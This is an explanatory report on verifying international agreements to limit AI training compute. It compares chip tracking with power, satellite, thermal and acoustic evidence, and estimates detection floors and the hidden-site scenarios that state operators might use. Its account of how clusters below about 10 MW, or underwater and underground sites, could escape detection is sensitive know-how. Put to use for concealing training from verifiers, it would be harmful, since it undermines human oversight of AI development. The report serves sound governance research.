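# Can energy, facility and model evidence replace chip-based verification of AI agreements?

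## What chip records let a verifier know, and why other evidence might take their place

An agreement to limit AI training would be a treaty in which states promise not to train AI models with more than a set amount of computation. So far such agreements are only proposals, most of them from researchers who fear that more capable systems could cause a catastrophe. Rival states are unlikely to sign one unless each can find out whether the others are keeping it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process for finding this out. The verifier does the checking, and the operator runs the computers.

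Most proposals for verifying AI agreements would track how many AI chips factories make, who buys them, where they end up and what they do there. A large computing site also uses a lot of electricity, gives off heat, occupies buildings and produces a model that can be tested. Whether this other evidence could replace chip records if they failed depends first on what a verifier can learn from those records.

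### What a verifier has to check

In training, a program works through a very large body of text or other data and gradually adjusts the billions of numbers (the weights) that determine a model's behaviour. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip) to train, while a cluster of only a few GPUs can run it afterwards. The drafts put their main limits on training because stopping a few enormous training runs is far easier than policing every machine that could run the resulting models.

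The limit is usually a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which the agreement bans or regulates a training run. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on fractional numbers. Proposed thresholds vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds outright bans in four of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Aaron Scher and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues chose 10^25, and both Anthony Aguirre and a group led by Andrea Miotti chose 10^27. The most powerful models of 2024 took about 10^25 FLOP, according to an estimate cited in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). Scher's draft, the strictest, would thus forbid runs a tenth the size of ones that companies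 had finished two years ago. It would also require monitoring of runs above 10^22 FLOP and require states to register any cluster larger than 16 H100s, the Nvidia chips that researchers use as a yardstick.

Checking such a rule involves two jobs, which Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The verifier must establish that the operator's account of its declared uses of computing power is true, and that there are no undeclared uses. The second job covers hidden data centres, scattered collections of chips, and spare hours on machines at declared sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, makes much the same division using two arms-control terms. Correctness means that known chips do what their owner says they do, and completeness means that the verifier knows of all the chips.

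### Why verification starts with chips

An AI model needs data, algorithms and computing hardware. Anyone can copy data and algorithms in seconds, but hardware is physical, which is why Harack and colleagues consider it the easiest of the three to control. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that leading models need large amounts of hardware, that those amounts are hard to overlook, and that states can withhold hardware and inspectors can measure it. It also comes from very few suppliers.

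Because chip production is so concentrated, counting chips at the factory is more practical than counting them after their sale, which would require visiting buyers all over the world. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of fabrication plants that matter for AI chips at fewer than 20.

Four steps in the chip supply chain each depend on very few companies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to fabricate almost all advanced logic, the part of a chip that does the calculating. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90 percent. Three firms make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that supplies data fast enough to keep the logic running. TSMC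 also dominates the last step, an advanced packaging process called CoWoS, which mounts logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring.

Recent market figures show no drop in supplier concentration. TSMC took a record 72.5 percent of the world's contract chip-making revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce data in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That figure includes older and simpler chips, where TSMC has more competitors. In HBM, revenue is shifting among the existing suppliers. Samsung's share rose to 33 percent in the same quarter, according to Jie's *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (2026). EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* gives SK hynix 50 percent and Micron 18 (the three shares add up to 101), and neither article's figures include a fourth supplier.

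Some of these narrow points are more useful than others for counting AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four leading American designers of AI chips, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, used only about 11 percent of leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. Most such wafers go into phones, personal computers and network equipment. It estimates that the same four companies took roughly 80 to 85 percent of CoWoS packaging, and nearly all the HBM that the world produced in the second half of 2025. Packages and memory stacks therefore give a much closer count of AI chips than wafers do.

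Outsiders with no right of inspection can estimate how much AI computing power has been sold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* used earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage to estimate that the AI chips sold so far amounted to more than 15 million H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, and *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by comparing the chips' peak rates of 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia, which reports its revenue from AI chips, and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium, where the evidence is mostly indirect.

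A verifier with a full count of AI chips can calculate the maximum number in hidden sites without searching for those sites, which no other evidence quite allows. If the verifier knows how many chips exist and has seen nearly all of them in monitored buildings, the number left over is the most that anybody could be hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip goes straight from the factory into a monitored site, the verifier needs to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement begins, because the hidden stock cannot grow afterwards.

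But a verifier cannot tell from a count what the chips are doing. The same chip can usually both train and run models, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that it will be easy to make chips that are incapable of useful training. For the declared sites, a verifier therefore needs measurements of chip activity as well as a register of chips. Some proposals would have the chips themselves take these measurements, and others would attach separate devices that the verifier trusts.

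### How the chip records could fail

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks what would have to happen for governments to lose the ability to restrain AI. Part of the answer concerns hardware, where the greatest difficulty is accounting for chips that have already left the factory. Smuggled chips have no sales records for investigators to follow. States may refuse to take part in tracking, stockpile chips before an expected ban, or keep them in military data centres that they will not open. Even a state that has honestly located every chip on its territory must still convince its rivals that it has. The risk depends on the absolute number of missing chips, so a register that covers 95 percent of the world's stock could still leave out enough for a large training run.

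Stockpiling ahead of a restriction has a recent precedent. Near the end of 2024, before new American export controls cut off HBM sales to China, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in a single month, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* puts the share of that quarter's HBM that the four American designers did not use at about 38 percent, which fits the reports of Chinese buying. These were components rather than finished chips, and outsiders could see enough of the trade to estimate it. Still, a treaty negotiated in public for a year or two would give buyers far more warning.

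New production is a smaller worry for now. AI chips would become substantially harder to track if many more factories in many more countries could make them, and Barnett mentions that a new manufacturing method might not need today's enormous plants. He does not expect one soon, because new semiconductor processes have historically taken decades to mature. SMIC, the largest Chinese contract manufacturer, did raise its revenue by 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026, reaching 5.4 percent of the world market. But 蘇 (2026), in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, attributes the rise to early stocking by PC makers, orders for the lesser chips that surround an AI processor, and a memory shortage, and does not list the main AI processors among the causes. Revenue shares would be little help in detecting a small plant that a state ran in secret, though Koopmanschap and Barten judge that no covert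 plant could make leading AI chips today. A wide spread of chip supply is therefore worth planning for, though the 2026 figures do not yet show one.

Chip-level evidence can also fail because states don't trust it. An operator might find a way to falsify the readings, and Barnett observes that suspicion alone may be enough to undermine an agreement. States could then fall back on cruder measures, such as showing inspectors every program the chips run. They could also switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but they would lose all the useful work the chips were doing. Barnett rates this failure as reversible and the other two as difficult to reverse. That seems right, because improving a distrusted sensor is easier than recalling a million chips whose locations are unknown.

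The three failures affect what a verifier knows in different ways. If the verifier can't trust the monitoring, it still knows how many chips there are but not what they are doing. If some existing chips were never tracked, the count is wrong, though new chips may still be easy to follow. If production is dispersed, the number of uncounted chips could grow every year. A substitute that makes up for one of these failures may not help with another.

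### From FLOP to chips to megawatts

Thresholds are in FLOP, while anyone looking at a building or an electricity meter deals in megawatts. One formula connects them:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed is the rate the manufacturer states. For an H100 it is 989 trillion operations per second, or about 10^15, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak the chip achieves in practice. It is below 100 percent because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Scher and Thiergart use 40 percent as an illustrative figure for training and 20 percent for inference. Over a 100-day training run, or 8.64 million seconds, one H100 therefore contributes 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million, or about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000 H100s for that long.

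The same paper estimates that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 MW of power, or 1.2 kW per chip including the rest of the server. At that rate, the run of 10^26 FLOP draws roughly 35 MW. The table gives the same calculation for other thresholds and for an operator willing to wait two years.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s, 100 days | Power, 100 days | H100s, two years | Power, two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
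| 10^24 | 290 | 0.35 MW | 40 | 0.05 MW |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 3.5 MW | 400 | 0.5 MW |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 35 MW | 4,000 | 5 MW |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 350 MW | 40,000 | 48 MW |

The power figures are accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. Koopmanschap and Barten allow 1 kW per H100. Parshall also estimates that the server draws about 1 kW per chip in practice, but adds 60 percent for cooling, which brings the total to 1.6 kW at the electricity meter. These estimates give a range of 29 to 46 MW for the 35 MW run. An operator with chips newer than the H100 will use less power for the same work.

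The right-hand columns matter more than the rounding, because a threshold in FLOP sets how much energy a run uses (about 83 gigawatt-hours for 10^26 FLOP on these assumptions) but not how much power it draws. An operator who accepts a run seven times as long can do the same training with a seventh of the chips and a seventh of the power. Slowing down works only up to a point, because a run that starts later with better hardware and methods will eventually overtake a slow one. Parshall calculates that limit at about two years under an agreement that also restrains AI research. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered, would need about five years to reach their threshold of 10^24 FLOP. One such cluster is harmless by itself, but many working together are a concern.

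### The case for doing without chip records

The argument that other evidence could replace chip records runs as follows:

1. Training above the threshold needs electricity, a way to get rid of heat, and buildings, whoever made the chips.
2. A verifier can observe those things.
3. A verifier can also test finished models.
4. So an agreement can do without chip records.

The first premise is close to physics, since practically all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Scher and colleagues rely on it when they compare a data centre holding hundreds of thousands of chips to a small city in its use of power, and note that public satellite images already show the transmission lines of aluminium smelters and desalination plants with similar needs. The comparison holds for a run of 10^27 FLOP, which takes 290,000 chips over 100 days. Their own draft, however, draws the line at 10^24,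 where 290 chips and a third of a megawatt are enough. How much the premise is worth depends on the threshold, and at the strict end it says only that a violator needs a modest building with a good electrical connection. (Scher and colleagues do not lean on it heavily. Their plan rests on tracking chips and moving them into monitored sites, with remote sensing as an independent check.)

Several authors build on the second premise. Wasil and colleagues expect infrared images to reveal large sites even when the buildings are hidden from view. They also think a decent measurement of the energy reaching a data centre could give an approximate FLOP count, by reversing the formula above, but add that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. Parshall looks for undeclared clusters in the load records of a national power grid, though he assumes that inspectors are already watching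 the declared sites and does not consider operators who generate their own power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies a declared site, where a power meter outside the chips can detect training that an operator has hidden among inference.

Model tests have a more limited role in this literature. Baker and colleagues include them only as a check on models that an operator has declared. Scher and Thiergart discuss how one state could prove to another that a test was run on the right model, and warn that the science of such tests is at an early stage. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers current techniques for reading a model's inner workings inadequate for proving anything to another party. None of these authors claims that model tests can expose an illegal training run, as opposed to confirming an honest declaration.

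None of these sources concludes that other evidence can replace chip-based verification. Barnett comes closest, suggesting that satellite images, analysis of power infrastructure and supply-chain paperwork could partly replace inspections at sensitive sites, though supply-chain paperwork is itself a kind of chip record. Baker and colleagues class satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements to their main methods. According to Harack and colleagues, a state can learn roughly what its rival is investing in computing and power without the rival's cooperation, but not the details of what the computers do.

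Scher and Thiergart argue against tracking data centres instead of chips in an appendix titled "Track AI Chips, Not Data Centers". They expect operators to learn to split one training run among many distant sites. A state that already had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000, each drawing about 6 MW, at a time when about 500 data centres worldwide had capacity for more than 10 MW. They add that more than 80 percent of the electricity data centres used at the time went to work other than AI, so inspectors would mostly visit irrelevant buildings, some of which hold government secrets. Chips are comparatively easy to track because their supply chain is narrow. Scher and Thiergart still favour monitoring both, and think monitoring data centres alone might be enough for domestic regulation, where operators have fewer ways to hide their activity.

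If chip supply did spread, only the last of these objections would lose its force. Small sites would be just as hard to find, and most data centres would still have nothing to do with AI. The verifier could also no longer put an upper limit on the number of hidden chips, so the search of buildings and power lines, which now supplements chip records, would have to be more thorough than it does today.

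### Four tests for a substitute

Wasil and colleagues ask that verification give warning of a violation before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage, and that it do so reliably, meaning that a violation would very probably be detected. Reliability has several parts that can fail separately, so it helps to ask four questions about each kind of evidence.

**Does the method find undeclared sites?** Some methods, such as metering power in a declared data centre, work only where the verifier already has access. Even an excellent method of this kind won't find a hidden site. Chip records help indirectly by showing that chips are missing, but they don't show where the chips are.

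**Can the method tell AI training from other activity?** Smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw megawatts around the clock, and a data centre that runs models (inference) looks much like one that trains them. A method that cannot separate these produces false alarms, which lead to inspections that the other state may resent. A verifier can use a chip register to rule out smelters, but not to tell training from inference.

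**Does the evidence resist disguise?** The opponent in most of these studies is a state with money and time. Wasil and colleagues suggest that it might build a data centre underground, release the waste heat into a large body of water, or put the data centre inside a power plant, where its electricity use would not stand out. Results from sites that made no effort to hide are a poor guide to how well a method would work against such a state. Chip records are also vulnerable to concealment, through smuggling and secret stockpiles.

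Evidence is more useful if it arrives before the model exists. A verifier can stop a training run if it learns of the run while the data centre is still being built, or even on day 30 of 100. Once the model is finished, the remedy is much weaker. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of a model's weights an unsolved problem, so even a state that had destroyed an illegal model could not prove it. Chip records can warn a verifier months before a run, because the operator must acquire the chips first, whereas evidence from the finished model comes too late to stop the training.

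## Finding data centres from satellite images and public records

Building a large data centre takes more than a year, and the work is visible in satellite images. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, Google began clearing land for its site in Omaha, Nebraska, in November 2021 and had the first building running by April 2024. Anyone watching the site from the start would have had more than two years' warning of any training there. Satellite images can therefore give early warning of a new data centre, provided someone knows which site to watch.

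The Omaha dates come from a public map of AI data centres that Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, builds from images and public records. The map covers 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power, which is the power available to the computers. Epoch AI's analysts have no right to inspect sites and no spy satellites, so their results roughly indicate the least a state could achieve when nobody is hiding the sites.

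### From a cleared field to a chip count

Most first leads come from text. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media posts among its sources, and a *New York Times* article first alerted the group to Amazon's data centres in Mississippi. When a lead gives only a county, the analysts search satellite images for freshly cleared land. They then compare the buildings with others the same company has built, which is how they confirmed the Amazon site in Madison County.

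Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory. Cooling equipment stands around the building or on its roof, usually as rectangular units with fans on top. Backup generators line the walls in rows. An electrical substation stands nearby, though in China a plain building often covers it, leaving only the cables visible.

The detail an analyst can see depends on pixel size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) finds that free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels 10 metres across, are enough to follow land clearing. Recognising the equipment requires pixels of 50 centimetres or less, and the small fans on some cooling units show clearly only when pixels are smaller than 30 centimetres.

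Permits supply some information that satellite images cannot. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American operators normally need an air-quality permit for them, and the permit documents list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough generators to run the whole site at peak demand, in which case their total capacity is a fair estimate of the site's power. This estimate is becoming less reliable for the largest AI sites.

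The next step is to turn the cooling equipment into megawatts. From the specifications of hundreds of products, Epoch AI worked out how much heat a unit can remove given its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The calculation is then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. A second formula gives the number of chips:

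number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the server and the network)

Epoch AI rarely knows which chips a building contains. It usually infers the chip type from its separate estimates of which chips each company owned at the time, assuming that chips go into service about three months after they are sold.

### How good the estimates are

A cooling unit may remove half or twice as much heat as the model predicts from its specifications, depending on how the operator runs it. In practice, Epoch AI's errors have been smaller. Its estimates were almost exact in the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, and elsewhere they were between 77 and 118 percent of a reference figure. It expects 80 percent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted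 the model to fit the same reference data after finding larger errors.

Mistaking one type of cooling for another causes larger errors. When the analysts took the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, the model returned 1.5 GW, which they recognised as unrealistic for a building of that size. Even when the count is correct, cooling capacity can be far higher than estimated IT power. At one building in Omaha, seven cooling towers gave 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit document, but Epoch AI puts IT power at only 79 MW for each building at the site. Some of the cooling is presumably spare, and a count of fans doesn't show how much.

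Estimating computation from megawatts is even less reliable, and it depends on chip records. Epoch AI gives Omaha's first and third buildings the same IT power, 79 MW, but estimates 40,000 H100-equivalents for the first and 111,000 for the third, which opened two years later and should hold newer chips. It projects about 400,000 for a fifth building with the same power in 2028. The images don't explain this tenfold range. Without chip records, a verifier could still estimate a site's power fairly well, but its estimate of computing capacity could be off by far more than the cooling model's factor of 1.4.

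Images are more dependable for checking what an operator has said about a known site than for finding an unknown one. Analysts already knew the locations of both sites described here. The Federation of American Scientists' report follows a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose builder, Khazna, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was not close to complete until around August. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had been offered permits for only 15.

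### What the map leaves out

404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported in November 2025 that Epoch AI's map covered about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the figure at 44 percent by September 2026 and 46 percent on 3 December. The December estimate has a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Much of the missing computing power may still be detectable, because Epoch AI concentrates on the United States, favours large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. However, it warns that many sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

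These percentages also depend on chip records. Epoch AI calculates them by dividing the computing power on its map by the total in its database of chip sales. Without that total, its analysts could still find data centres but could not tell what share of the world's capacity they had mapped.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' report, whose author contributed to Epoch AI's project, visible-light images may not be suited to finding even very large data centres from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic. The earliest image of the Ajman site, taken five months before the announcement, shows little more than two fenced construction yards and some storage units. Amazon's standard data centre is harder to identify because it has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips are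 packed more densely.

Public leads will also be scarcer in a country that doesn't publish permits. Epoch AI has analysed a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia and estimated its capacity at 7 percent of the largest American site's. The method can therefore work on a known site in China, but finding an unknown one is a different task. Baker and colleagues expect images to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites, so false alarms would waste inspectors' time. If a search covered a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, inspectors would visit 10,000 buildings needlessly, far more than the total number of data centres above 10 MW in the world.

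### What heat adds

A thermal infrared camera records heat instead of reflected sunlight, so it can help show whether a finished building is in use. The analytics company SynMax flew a thermal drone over a new data centre at Vineland and found the rooftop cooling units installed but uniformly cold. The company's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* concludes that the building was not yet running. Ordinary images can sometimes show whether a site is running too. Epoch AI's *Google Lancaster* treats visible steam at Google's Lancaster site as clear evidence of operation.

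A rival state can refuse drones access to its airspace. Satellites don't need that access, but most thermal satellites produce coarse images. The best commercial ones now reach a resolution of 3.5 metres, and SatVu (2025) released an image at that resolution that shows the cooling systems and substations of a site in Rockdale, Texas. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that the site, a bitcoin mine, consumes 700 MW. The image is good evidence that a very large site gives off visible heat, but it provides little evidence about a 10 MW site. The heat of a bitcoin mine is also much like that of an AI cluster.

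Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre might stand out by staying within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips run constantly. They don't expect satellite images to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and they think some industrial buildings may also be hard to rule out.

### Why small sites disappear

All of these methods work best on large sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten try to find the size below which the methods stop working. They consider sites of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents, assuming at first that the operator doesn't try to hide. Satellites work only at the two larger sizes, mostly because of the cooling equipment.

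A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could fit into 2,000 square metres, but it has to get rid of about 10 MW of heat. Cooling towers and large water-cooled chiller plants are economical only above roughly 5 to 10 MW, so few small buildings have them. Among American commercial buildings, 43 percent of those larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to attract attention, but it doesn't prove that the building is a data centre, because 3 percent of smaller buildings is still a great many.

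For a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents, the operator would normally choose air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same ones. A cluster of 100 fits into a 12-metre container, and its outdoor units resemble the packaged air conditioners found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Better cameras would not solve this problem, because ordinary buildings have the same or similar cooling equipment.

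The experimental support for a detection floor near 10 MW comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program for recognising data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). One of the 0.5 MW sites was a university cluster. They do not explain how Clymer built the program, how many larger sites he tested or how often it mistook other buildings for data centres.

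Four sites are very few, since a program that could find half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. The sample also contains nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's true limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis, and that more effort or an intelligence agency's equipment might reveal smaller sites. The facts about cooling equipment are better evidence than the classifier for a floor of about 10 MW, and they suggest that visibility declines gradually as sites get smaller.

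### Which limits the visible sites could break

Whether a floor of 10,000 H100-equivalents is low enough depends on what a site just below it could train. Under the earlier assumptions (16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilisation), such a site performs about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The table gives the equivalent figures for the other sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Cooling visible from above | FLOP in 100 days | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
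|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Large arrays of towers or chillers | 3.5 × 10^26 | 7 hours | 290 days |
| 10,000 | Towers or a chiller plant, unusual for the building's size | 3.5 × 10^25 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like a hospital's | 3.5 × 10^24 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | Ordinary air conditioners | 3.5 × 10^23 | 290 days | 790 years |

This method could detect violations of the 10^27 FLOP bans that Aguirre and Miotti's group have each proposed. A single site at the detection floor would complete only a quarter of a banned run in two years, the longest that Parshall thinks a slow run stays worthwhile. An operator would have to link at least four such sites or build something larger and more visible. But this depends on the hardware. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Omaha's fifth building, the 40,000 H100-equivalents needed for a two-year run would draw only about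 8 MW.

Both proposals also require licences for training runs above 10^25 FLOP, the level at which Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training. A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents, with rooftop chillers like a hospital's, would reach that level in 290 days. Satellite images could therefore help to enforce the bans in Aguirre's and Miotti's proposals but not their licensing rules, and they could not enforce Al Ramiah's ban. This conclusion would hardly change if the classifier's true limit were 3.2 MW, because a site of that size would reach 10^25 FLOP in about three months.

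In 100 days, a site at the floor could do about 35 times the 10^24 FLOP limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. That draft estimates that such a site would reach the limit in 1.2 days, because it assumes two and a half times as much useful work from each chip as this calculation does. Its ratings of detection methods agree with Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis. The draft rates satellite and aerial surveillance as very useful for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more and unreliable at 1,000, and lists no use for it at 100 or 16. Its timetable has states bring the clusters above 10,000 under monitoring on the first day and spend the next two years on the rest. For the smallest clusters, it relies on operators' reports, whistleblowers and tracking chips through the supply chain.

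## How well disguised or hidden sites can be detected

The 10 MW floor for satellite images applies to operators who don't try to hide their sites. A state that broke an AI agreement presumably would, and there is little research on how well any method detects hidden sites. The best evidence comes from a survey of detection methods, a detailed study of data centres on the seabed, and the history of secret nuclear plants.

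### How far concealment raises the floor

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a verifier cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They expect satellites and aircraft to detect unconcealed sites of either size. For hidden sites, they rate satellites, aircraft and electricity records as only partly effective at 100,000 H100-equivalents and ineffective at 10,000, though they still think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They based these ratings on reasoning rather than trials against hidden sites, and they list active concealment among the questions that researchers have not studied enough.

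After a tenfold rise, satellite images would no longer be enough to enforce even a ban on runs of 10^27 FLOP. A hidden site of 50,000 H100-equivalents would finish such a run in about 580 days, within the two years that Parshall allows for a slow run.

Chip records currently set only a loose limit on how many chips a state could hide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. A million H100s could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about a month.

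### Data centres on the seabed

Baker and colleagues name underwater sites among those that inspectors would struggle to find. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a leading model at such a site, and whether anyone would notice.

An underwater data centre is a set of sealed capsules on the seabed, cooled by the surrounding water. A cable from the shore supplies power and carries data. Microsoft's Project Natick ran 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, using 240 kW. The Chinese company Highlander operates the only commercial sites. Its newest, which is near Shanghai and only partly submerged, was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026.

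The study's scenario is far larger, with 100,000 H100s. The chips alone would draw about 70 MW, and the rest of the servers and the network would bring the total to about 150 MW. Newer, denser hardware could raise it to 200 MW. Teague and colleagues assume 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. No independently verified underwater capsule has drawn 2 MW.

They do not consider power or cooling a serious obstacle. Submarine cables already carry gigawatts, and a site in the sea has an advantage in cooling. The main difficulty is maintenance. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. Some common repairs must be done by hand, such as unplugging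 and reseating an optical transceiver or cleaning dust off a fibre. A sealed capsule would have to be raised from the seabed before anyone could make these repairs.

Natick's servers failed at about an eighth of the usual rate on land, which Microsoft attributed to the dry nitrogen inside the capsule and the absence of people bumping into things. But Natick contained no GPUs, and Teague and colleagues do not expect nitrogen to prevent failures in the optical links. Not every interruption requires a repair, because software can move work to healthy machines. A state could therefore install many spare chips and connections and leave the broken ones in place. Teague and colleagues think this would work but would take a lot of money and time.

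They then estimate what different sensors would detect. For heat, the question is how much the site would warm the surface of the sea:

warming = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of site × depth of mixing)

In a calm lake, 150 MW of heat might be noticeable, because it would warm the surface by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer, when only the top 10 metres mix. In most open coastal water, currents would spread the heat so widely that the warming would be smaller than natural variation, which is 0.3 to 0.5°C even in the steadier ocean basins. Satellites have tracked the warm plume of a 5,900 MW nuclear plant in South Korea for up to 100 km, but that plant releases its heat at one point on the surface. Sharper thermal cameras such as SatVu's would not solve the problem, because they lack the infrared bands needed to measure sea temperature accurately.

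Sound is slightly more promising. Electrical transformers hum at 100 or 120 Hz, twice the mains frequency. Teague and colleagues estimate that the whole cluster would produce 127 to 147 decibels, less than the roughly 156 from a single offshore wind turbine, and that an underwater microphone could detect it from 5 to 20 km away. A state's territorial sea extends 22 km from its coast, so the microphone would probably have to be inside it. The US Navy's submarine-tracking network can detect sounds from much further away, but it relies on a deep ocean layer that carries sound over long distances, and existing underwater data centres are in shallow water.

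Even a clear recording would not identify a data centre, because ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies. To confirm a suspicion, a verifier could send a small underwater vehicle to map the seabed with sonar. The vehicle could cover the whole site in a modest number of passes, but an alert state would probably notice it. Teague and colleagues therefore think an agreement would have to permit such surveys explicitly, and would regard a refusal as suspicious in itself.

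An undersea site is more visible during construction than during operation. Ordinary cameras and radar can't detect a capsule 30 metres down, but they can detect the ships and shipyards needed to put it there. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the heavy cables that carry power. Few shipyards can build large pressure hulls, since only 14 to 17 countries can make full-sized submarines. Radar satellites can spot a ship that has switched off its tracking transponder, and are already used this way against sanctions evasion and illegal fishing. This would not help if the operator had laid the cable before the agreement began, or if the work looked like any other commercial job.

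Maintenance would give the verifier another chance to detect the site, because ships servicing the capsules would be visible from space. An operator who avoided servicing them would have to accept a slower and more expensive run. A finished site could still go undetected, but Teague and colleagues think a verifier who watched the right ships and yards would be more likely to catch it during construction or maintenance.

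Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would be more likely to hide a data centre underground or inside an ordinary industrial building than underwater. Technicians could reach the machines in either place, and deliveries and staff would attract little attention at a working factory. Once running, such sites might be easier to detect than an underwater one, but Teague and colleagues do not estimate by how much. They also discuss land sites only briefly, so the more likely hiding places have received less study than underwater sites.

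### The record of secret nuclear plants

States have hidden industrial plants from inspectors before. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, almost every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to make them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports excellent results at declared plants. In about 50 years, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under comprehensive IAEA safeguards. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities instead, and the agency's basic safeguards, which were not designed to find such places, missed them in all four.

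Iraq ran its secret nuclear weapons programme in buildings next to declared facilities. Other countries learned how close Iraq had come to a weapon only in 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War and about a decade after the work began. The IAEA concluded that a building in Syria had very likely been an undeclared nuclear reactor, but only several years after Israel bombed it.

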